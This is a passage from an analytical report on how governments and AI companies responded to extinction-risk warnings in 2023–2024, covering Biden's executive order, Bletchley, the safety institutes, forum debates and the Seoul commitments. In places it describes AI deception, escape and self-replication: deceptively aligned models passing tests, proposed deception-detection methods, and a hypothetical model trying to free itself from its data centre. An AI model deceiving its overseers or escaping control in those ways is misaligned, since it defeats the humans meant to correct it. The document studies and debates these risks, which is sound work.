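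One commenter worried that if people raised the alarm and nothing very bad happened for a few years, the public would conclude that the doomsayers had overreacted, and the next warning would be harder to give. That worry looks more perceptive now than it probably did then.

The two calls reached the White House within a day. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), held on 30 March, a reporter told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI expected "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development paused indefinitely. He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed. She said at least five times that the administration had a "comprehensive process" and referred three times to its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2013 forecast that officials would answer a new worry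 with a policy they already had. The British government's plan for AI regulation, published on the same day as the letter, likewise left AI to existing regulators, with no new law at first.

### The Senate hearing and the extinction statement

Officials soon began to take the risks more seriously. On 16 May, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). He suggested an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Marcus also wanted an agency, with safety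 reviews before release. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

A licence would be an enforceable limit on development, well beyond anything the US government had considered for AI. The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators at the hearing who supported a federal AI agency: the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham. In September Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that would create a licensing body, but Congress never passed such a law.

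One exchange shows how far apart the witnesses' and senators' worries could be. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own nightmare. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Later in the hearing, Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong, but he did not mention extinction.

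How much regulation Altman wanted in practice is also doubtful. About a week later, in London, he said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then under negotiation. He withdrew the remark within days. Objecting to the Act was consistent with favouring licences for future superhuman systems, but the Act was the law legislators were about to pass.

Altman did mention extinction two weeks after the hearing, when he signed the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The one-sentence statement, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had pioneered the neural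 networks behind these systems. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories from the field.

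The sentence proposes no policy, so it was easy to sign for people who would never have agreed on a moratorium, including executives whose companies were training the next models. For the same reason, the signatures are weak evidence that the signatories would accept any particular limit. The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that AI would have no fire alarm, meaning no signal that makes it socially safe to act. A list of several hundred respected names comes fairly close to such a signal, though the signatories still had to decide what to do next.

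Politicians began to repeat the sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September. The change had begun slightly earlier in Britain, where Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. His office's account of the meeting included "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Observers disagree about how much of this the advocates caused. All of it counts as statements on the scale, although the summit would also need staff.

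### Promises in Washington and a taskforce in London

On 21 July President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to what Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes as eight non-binding rules. The first was to have both staff and outsiders test systems for dangers before release. The tests were to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and whether a model could copy itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) also lists protection for model weights (the numbers produced by training, which would let a thief run the model), a process for watermarking AI-made sound and pictures, and public reports on what each system can and cannot do.

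The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so no company had to go back and test GPT-4. Some of the promises called for third-party oversight, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), but the companies did not agree on who the third party would be or what would follow if it found a problem. Breaking a public promise might have carried some legal risk, because US regulators can sue a company that deceives its customers, but the law that lets them do so was not designed for catastrophes.

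The commitments resemble a duty to test, but legally they are only statements that companies made at the government's request. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House presented them as a start and promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order came three months later, but the legislation did not follow.

Britain spent money first. On 24 April ministers had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The money was originally meant at least as much to help Britain build and use them as to make them safe. In June Sunak appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". By September Hogarth had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, turned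 it towards testing models for dangerous abilities, and put Bengio and Paul Christiano on its advisory board. Christiano had predicted in 2013 that governments would grow more concerned as advanced AI approached, and the British government had now done so.

The taskforce's £100 million was roughly what GPT-4 cost to train, based on Altman's remark that the price was more than $100 million. This was a very large sum for a government team studying AI's dangers, and apparently more than any other state had spent on such work. The taskforce was a public body with staff and a budget, but it had no legal power over any company. It depended on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their June promise to give Britain early or priority access to their models.

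### How the American reporting duty worked

Biden signed his order on 30 October, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Most of its 36 pages cover subjects such as workers, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 matters most for catastrophic risk. It created a duty to report, which worked in five steps.

1. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets a president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. He needed an existing law because Congress had not passed one on AI.
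2. He gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models".
3. He defined such a model by what it can do. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.
4. Since nobody can check this before a model exists, he set a temporary threshold in computation. Reports were due for any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the line was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department could change both.
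5. Companies above the line had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from intruders. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they guarded them, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

Owners of very large computing clusters had a separate duty to report where they were and how much computing power they had.

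The definition gives three examples of dangerous tasks. The first two, helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and carrying out powerful cyberattacks, are forms of misuse. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This put something very close to the pessimists' main fear into a binding presidential order, seven months after the US president's spokeswoman laughed about it. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies also had to disclose any test results on whether a model could replicate itself.

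Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

This is 38 percent of the threshold, even though the model was among the most capable in the world at the time. A successor with twice the parameters and twice the training text would have required four times the computation, about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and Meta would have had to report the plan before training began. At the yearly growth rate that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a company with a model at Llama's level might have crossed the threshold with its next one.

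The biological threshold was much easier to reach. In June 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model trained on proteins. Training it took about $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the general threshold but ten times the biological one.

The reporting threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the number format common in training, so a cluster needed around 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Nobody is known to have had a cluster that size in 2023. A developer could cross the model threshold with far fewer chips, and would then have to report the model but not the cluster. For example, a cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40 percent of capacity performs $10^{19}$ operations per second and reaches the model threshold of $10^{26}$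 operations in $10^{7}$ seconds, or about 116 days.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. This provision relied on a different law, which covers national emergencies, and is closer to the 2022 chip restrictions on China than to a safety measure.

By outside estimates, no model released while the order was in force had clearly crossed $10^{26}$ operations. The reporting requirement could still apply, because it covered planned training runs. Learning of a run in advance gives a government back some of the response time it would lose in a fast takeoff. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to demand the reports.

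The government could do little with the reports it received. Developers needed no licence, and section 4.2 gave no official the power to delay or stop a training run, even if the results were alarming. Before the government issued its guidance, companies did not have to run any tests. They only had to report the results of tests they had conducted, so a company that tested less had less to disclose. The penalty under the 1950 law for wilfully refusing to comply is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial to such companies, but the prison term might matter to their executives.

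The order's legal basis was fragile too. An executive order can only use powers that Congress has already granted, and critics soon argued that a law about defence production did not authorise the government to require routine reports on commercial software. The next president can also cancel an order with a signature. That happened on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed the order, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

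Even so, this was a legally binding duty to disclose, and it applied to leading companies in the government's own country. No other measure of 2023 placed such a duty on the developers of frontier models in the US or Britain. It was a small step for people who wanted a halt, but any halt would need the same information about who is training what, and where.

Marc Rotenberg, who runs a research centre on AI and democracy, objected to the order from the other direction. In Communications of the ACM he described it as having fewer guardrails than lane markers and complained that the safety agenda had displaced an earlier one about fairness. He blamed technology executives and AI experts, who had raised the White House's concern about existential risk. The order devotes a principle to equity and civil rights, so "displaced" seems too strong. His complaint is still useful evidence of the influence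 of people worried about extinction, because he was not trying to flatter them. He also wrote that governments had rarely moved so fast outside wartime.

### Bletchley

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In a speech a week earlier, he had mentioned the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely, which he considered unlikely. He said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because he did not see how to write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. But he also thought that companies should not assess their own work.

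Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. They included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Nigeria and most of the large European states. The governments wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They attributed the risks to misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". AI researchers had been concerned about both routes to catastrophe for years, but the declaration describes them in careful diplomatic language and does not use the word "extinction".

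The declaration is a non-binding statement, like that of Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, though it had many more signatories and the danger they described had not yet materialised. The governments resolved to cooperate in identifying and understanding the risks, to act "as appropriate", to support a network of scientific research, and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of proportionate and "pro-innovation" regulation. A government that preferred not to regulate could cite that wording in its defence.

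China's signature mattered most. Sunak had faced pressure at home not to invite Beijing. At the opening session, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. In 2021 Yudkowsky had thought that two governments somewhere might get as far as a talk between cabinet officials. Bletchley got about that far and included more countries than he had imagined.

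Governments found it easier to agree that AI posed a danger than to agree on which danger. In a speech at the American embassy in London during the summit, US vice president Kamala Harris asked whether losing benefits because of a faulty algorithm was not also existential for the person affected. Rotenberg reports her plea to consider "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her examples were real harms, and a government can work on them and on extinction at the same time. But "existential" had meant the end of the human species, and now it also covered a wrongful arrest, so a government could claim to be addressing existential risk without doing anything about extinction.

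On the second day a smaller group of countries, mostly American allies and without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. This agreement was also voluntary, but it went further than the declaration by covering specific companies and models that did not exist yet. Sunak also commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, which a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament described as a way to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The next summits were planned for South Korea within six months and France about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023).

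Britain still had no plan for a law on frontier models, but the EU did, and its negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act that December.

### Two institutes

The hosts of that week's events, Britain and the United States, each announced an AI safety institute. The British institute was the taskforce, renamed and made permanent. It would test advanced models, do its own safety research, and share what it learned with other governments. Ministers said it was not a regulator. Harris announced the American institute, a new body, on 1 November. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but has no power to enforce them. The institute's job was to turn Biden's order into practical guidance on testing models and to run some tests itself.

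The British institute had much more money. It inherited the £100 million, worth about $125 million at the time, and the government promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. The American institute opened with no budget of its own. In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it, about a twelfth of the British sum, although most of the leading developers had their headquarters in the United States.

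Hogarth had begun hiring in the summer, partly from the leading AI companies and universities, and by May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical staff. The American one had no director until February 2024, when the Commerce Department appointed Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden. Christiano joined in April as its head of AI safety. His appointment may be the clearest sign of how much had changed since the blog debates of the previous decade, in which he had been one of the more hopeful participants.

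Neither institute could compel a developer to do anything, and a company could legally refuse either one access to its models. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department as a whole, rather than the American institute, a legal right to reports and test results, but no right to examine the models themselves. The British institute had the staff to examine a model properly but no legal right to see one.

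## How the surge was read in late 2023 and early 2024

On 1 November 2023, while governments were meeting at Bletchley, Matthew Barnett published one of the first serious attempts to check the old forecasts against events. He worked at Epoch, a research institute that studies AI trends. (He is not the Peter Barnett of MIRI who co-wrote the plan for an off switch.) His essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many of the pessimists write, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the year's events had shown that the pessimists were wrong about how society would respond, and readers on both sites replied at length.

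### An inattentive humanity

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Barnett claimed that many stories about AI catastrophe share a rarely stated premise, which he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Under this premise, people fail to pay attention to the risk, and governments pass no substantial safety rules unless a few well-informed researchers intervene dramatically.

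One of his examples was a scenario that Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had published in 2022. In it, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, one model tries to start a cult that will free it from its data centre, and a medical model hacks a large computing cluster, but the public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert, who had written about sleepwalk bias in 2016, found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to be followed by many others, but that harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

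Barnett thought 2023 had strengthened Schubert's case. He listed Biden's order, the British summit, the extinction statement, the Senate hearing, the pause letter and the heavy press coverage, and pointed out that all this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. If chatbots could cause this much alarm, a thousand deaths would presumably cause more. This is a good argument against Hobbhahn's scenario, but much of the list is poor evidence about governments, because campaigners and scientists produced the letter and the statement, and only Biden's order placed a legal duty on a company.

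Barnett traced the premise to an older picture of how AI would arrive, which Yudkowsky had described in a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team has a few deep insights and builds a program smart enough to rewrite itself, which then far surpasses people within weeks or hours. No government would regulate the project, because nobody outside the team would know it mattered. Barnett thought the literal version of Yudkowsky's scenario was very unlikely by 2023, when investors valued single AI companies at around $100 billion.

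Some readers thought he had refuted the wrong part of the argument. One answered that the 2011 debate was about whether a program with the right algorithms could become superhuman quickly, and had little to do with who would build it. Another still expected takeoff to last months, and thought weeks more likely than years. These objections are reasonable, because an AI industry can be large and conspicuous for a decade and still produce a very fast takeoff at the end. The events of 2023 made it hard to believe that AI would arrive unnoticed, but they gave almost no evidence about how long the last stage would take.

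### Rules that tighten as AI improves

Barnett expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, and to tighten and extend those rules as the public grew more afraid of losing control of AI. He argued that people think ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also expected capabilities to grow noticeably over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate failures and officials time to react. He did not claim that the measures of 2023 were sufficient.

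He tested the forecast on a hard case. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that governments would not adopt any system of tests "robust to deceptive alignment". A deceptively aligned model behaves well in tests to hide goals its developers did not intend, so passing an ordinary test is no evidence that a model is safe.

Barnett gave 60 to 90 percent to the United States adopting, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He suggested what such rules might ask of developers:

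- test the model rigorously inside a simulation;
- alter its weights so that it is in effect drunk, then question it;
- have a second model act as a lie detector;
- search its internal workings for hidden motives;
- make many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

He raised the range to 75 to 94 percent for the scenario in which AI that transforms the world arrives before 2035. That fits his theory that more capable AI should produce more fear and therefore more rules.

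Barnett and Habryka could both be right, though. Barnett asked only for sensible tests and said he was not claiming any would be foolproof, while Habryka doubted that governments would require robust ones. Congress could require every test on the list, and a clever enough model could still pass them. A law passed in 2034 would also count in Barnett's favour even if the dangerous model had arrived in 2031. His number is mainly a forecast of whether officials will care about deception. He expected them to adjust weak rules as evidence about the difficulty accumulated.

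Barnett's advice annoyed some readers more than his forecast did. He argued that if regulation was coming anyway, people worried about AI should campaign less for regulation in general and work harder on making it good. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with support from both parties. The act made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself was legal, and some critics think it discouraged research on computer security. Barnett feared hasty rules of this kind more than he feared neglect. He repeated the view on 25 April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a list of beliefs that made him less likely to support heavy regulation of AI. One was that "the default social response to AI will likely be strong".

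### Enough, and for how long?

Britain's new institute gave Barnett's supporters early evidence. SammyDMartin, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute planned to test whether models deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene. It planned these tests even though nobody had yet observed a deceptively aligned model. He considered it settled that at least one major government would worry about deception, and he thought superficial tests were unlikely to reassure it.

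He also argued that the pessimists had misread why governments did nothing in 2021. It seemed obvious to them how powerful AI would become, so they concluded that governments were incapable of acting, when officials had not understood the evidence. This is a plausible account of 2021, but it is weaker against the argument from the pandemic, because by 2022 every official understood that pandemics kill people, and they still had not agreed to the ban that Soares wanted.

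A LessWrong commenter was also pleasantly surprised that governments had been more "directionally right" than expected, but saw this as no reason to expect precision. The commenter doubted that anyone knew how to carry out the institute's plans, because people use the word "deception" for several different things, each of which may need its own test, and nobody had the tools to catch the most dangerous kinds.

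Others were hardly reassured. One LessWrong commenter wrote that engineers can usually explain how a dangerous project works and predict what it will do before they run it. Nobody could do this for advanced AI, the commenter argued, and until somebody could, "little short of a Stop is going to reduce my alarm much". The commenter found the measures of 2023 slightly encouraging, but only because they made an eventual worldwide halt a little more likely.

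Greg Colbourn, on the other forum, was worried because a moratorium was not being considered at Bletchley. He estimated that people were accepting a risk of catastrophe from advanced AI of about 10 percent, at least 1,000 times the risk they accept from nuclear power. Barnett had written that he saw no strong evidence that alignment is hard enough to require an indefinite halt, and Colbourn replied that he saw no strong evidence that it isn't.

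This disagreement is mostly about AI and only slightly about governments, as both Barnett and the commenter who wanted a stop acknowledged. An order that makes companies report their test results is real progress if ordinary testing can catch most dangerous behaviour, but those results mean very little if no existing test works.

By November 2023 several readers also worried that the attention would not last, a possibility none of the older forecasts had included. Harrison Durland agreed that the past few weeks should change the minds of people who, like Soares, had expected nothing useful from governments. But he feared that action would be "delayed, watered down, and/or diverted to less-existential risks" until governments moved on to the next crisis. He wanted somebody to study past cases to find how often a burst of political talk leads to action, which would have been a better basis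 for a forecast than anything else in the discussion.

A LessWrong commenter admitted having underestimated how much regulation would come and how quickly, but told Barnett that he was drawing conclusions too early and that the trend might reverse. On the other forum, JWS was confident that it would not, because AI risk was now a semi-mainstream political issue and "the genie can't be put back in the bottle". *Have we already lost?* later noted that the next US administration explicitly opposed or revoked many of the developments that had looked hopeful.

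One LessWrong reader gave a roughly 40 percent chance that respected AI safety people from different camps would clearly indicate, by late 2025, that Biden's order had been largely unhelpful or disappointing. The order might, for example, have served as cover for speeding AI up, or have moved safety researchers into impressive-looking government jobs with little influence. The reader argued that governments want AI for power and profit, and are practised at writing policies that satisfy an interest group without achieving much.

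The forecast is better than most in this debate because it could be proved wrong by a fixed date and the reader promised to lose credit if the order did substantial good. Its weakness is that it is judged by whether "respected" people are disappointed, and people in different camps can be disappointed for opposite reasons. The reader also did not list the simplest way the order could disappoint them, which was that the next president would cancel it.

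### New models or organised advocates?

Barnett believed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably prompted the surge, because governments reacted within months of their release, after years of warnings about AI that had little effect. Several readers objected that the measures had not "just happened". One wrote that people in the AI safety community had worked hard for them, and that the lesson was to do more of the same.

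If capable models cause government attention, it should grow as the models improve, whoever is lobbying. If the attention depends on advocates, it could fade because their opponents outspend them or because they take Barnett's advice and work on something else.

Some of the evidence that readers offered in the advocates' favor was weak. Ulrik Horn cited a ranking of think tanks on AI that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, which is much older and better known. SiebeRozendal would not rely on the ranking after finding that it was based on a survey of a large pool of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers, and that some little-known institutes were near the top. He did think that years of groundwork had made it easy for Hinton and Bengio to read the arguments and then go public, which is plausible but hard to measure.

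A LessWrong commenter suggested that a better test was to look at places where people worried about extinction had less influence. China had rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, on deepfakes from January 2023 and on generative AI from that August. A draft Chinese standard called for red-team tests, though mostly for misbehaviour unrelated to catastrophe. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before extinction was a mainstream worry. The commenter concluded that governments are quite willing to regulate AI without being prompted by worries about extinction. But key parts of Biden's order seemed "acutely influenced" by that concern, and without it the order would probably have looked more like the 2022 Blueprint.

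Both comparisons are imperfect. Carnegie Endowment (2024) finds that from around 2020 some of China's most prominent computer scientists and influential policy advisers were publicly discussing the safety of frontier AI, and a Chinese standards committee had mentioned algorithmic "self-improvement" in a 2019 white paper. In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute had been asking since 2021 for the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. China's government also has its own reasons to control what chatbots tell people. Still, both cases are consistent with the idea that governments regulate new technology by habit, but that somebody has to persuade them to include loss of control.

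The advocates had people in Congress, federal agencies and the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was the main funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had also launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, with a $55 million grant in 2019. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting in WIRED, traces the October 2022 restrictions on chip exports to China to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, who later helped write Biden's executive order on AI.

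These advisers were in government before ChatGPT, yet in October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint that did not address extinction, and the chip restrictions were aimed at a rival. Transformer reported that key officials became increasingly concerned about human-level AI only after ChatGPT. So the advisers' presence was not enough, and the models probably explain the timing. The advisers better explain the content, since a minister alarmed by a chatbot would not think of a reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, or a clause on models that evade human control, without advice.

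In London, one of the first partners of Hogarth's taskforce was the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement and also received money from Open Philanthropy. Sunak adopted much of the advocates' language but introduced no rules, and Platformer's newsletter article *The case for a little AI regulation* contrasts his talk of existential risk with his light-touch, business-friendly approach. The advocates influenced speeches, spending and research there, but not legislation.

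Readers who credited the advocates also objected to Barnett's 2035 forecast, which he had turned into a question on a prediction market. They said it would show only what happened with people lobbying for safety, while his advice depended on what would happen without them. Barnett replied that predicting a world without the advocates' intervention was relatively valueless, because they would almost certainly intervene. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it undermines his advice, since a forecast that assumes advocates will keep working gives them no reason to stop.

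### MIRI turns to policy

In January 2024 MIRI, the pessimists' own institute, announced that its main priorities were now policy and public communication, ahead of technical research (MIRI 2024). It aimed to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

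Part of the reason was that MIRI had spent 2017 to 2020 on a new research programme that Soares then judged to have largely failed, and some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median estimate was that AI with broad human-level abilities was nine years away. On that estimate, governments probably had less than a decade to agree on a halt.

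Bourgon also saw a "glimmer of hope" because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI expected. He called their responses "pretty reasonable". Harlan Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter early that year, reported that Yudkowsky's article had been the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. He also cited the "concerned questioning" at the White House as a sign of the article's impact, but did not mention that the press secretary had laughed.

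Bourgon's best example was a closed Senate forum in December on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", where he was one of sixteen guests. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for how likely a person thinks it is that AI ends in catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of 2023.

The change of strategy alone would be weak evidence that the pessimists had become more hopeful about governments, because an organisation that loses faith in its first plan will turn to its second even if the second looks no better than before. MIRI's admission of surprise is stronger evidence, but MIRI was surprised only that people listened. Its list of encouraging developments includes neither Biden's order nor the Bletchley summit, which were central to Barnett's case. MIRI had revised its view of whether officials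 would pay attention, but still thought they had done far from enough.

It had also moved some way from Soares's view that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. Bourgon now thought that even if governments refused to halt large training runs, MIRI could set precedents for them to build on after "a major, but not existential" AI disaster. The off switch serves the same purpose, since governments would build it before deciding to use it.

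Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the overall choice to put policy ahead of research, and her dissent appeared in a footnote. She agreed that policy work could help in the short term, but she thought MIRI was stronger at research and did not want to count on substantial regulatory success within one to three years. She expected more from persuading the leaders of AI laboratories and building a scientific consensus on the risks. She also wanted research that regulators could use, such as ways to base safety standards on measurable quantities. Soon afterwards MIRI started a small technical governance team, initially made up of her and Peter Barnett.

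In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development and worried that most laws meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises" (MIRI, 2024). It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore rejected advice to be more diplomatic. Other organisations were already making deals and softening the message, and MIRI preferred to say publicly what it claimed many of their staff would admit only in private.

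A critic in the comments put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent if there was no global pause. The critic also complained that MIRI made few predictions about the years before the catastrophe, so nobody could check its theory until it was too late. This complaint is mostly fair, but how governments would react to AI was one of the few things the pessimists had predicted about those years, and MIRI had just conceded that policymakers were listening more than it had expected.

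## 2024: new commitments and institutes, and the veto of SB 1047

MIRI's fear that legislators would reduce safety laws to ineffective compromises was soon tested. On 21 May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill intended to stop the largest AI models from causing mass casualties. The same day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to do much of what the bill would have required. By the end of the year the bill had been vetoed, most of the companies were still working to fulfil their promises, and government testers from several countries had begun to compare results.

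### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to Bletchley. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Under the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, each company would:

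1. assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
3. explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
4. decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one.

A company that could not get the risk back below the threshold would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the next summit, in France.

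The commitment to stop went beyond anything companies had promised the White House in 2023. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. On the scale of responses this is a statement, although the companies promised a limit on development.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, including for AI's help with biological and chemical weapons. Shared thresholds might have been less arbitrary. China was less involved than it had been at Bletchley. It did not sign the summit's main declaration, as Ritchie and colleagues note, although a Chinese company signed the commitments.

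The deadline for the frameworks was 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had written a framework for AI on its own devices, and four companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the companies more strictly. It found that ten of the sixteen had failed to keep some part of the promise, and it graded none above B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the Midas Project's results as six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short.

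Some of the frameworks also contained qualifications that are missing from the Seoul text. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Google warned that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, but no company will stop if each waits for the others.

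By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including some that signed after Seoul. That month's version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Six companies are on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the frameworks were often worded too vaguely to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

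The Seoul summit still had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before it, but seven more of the original sixteen signatories published theirs afterwards. A regulator who wanted to make such promises binding could now start from these documents.

### The network of institutes

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, also launched a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit. Ten countries and the EU had said they wanted one in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The network's ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were only potential members of the network, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

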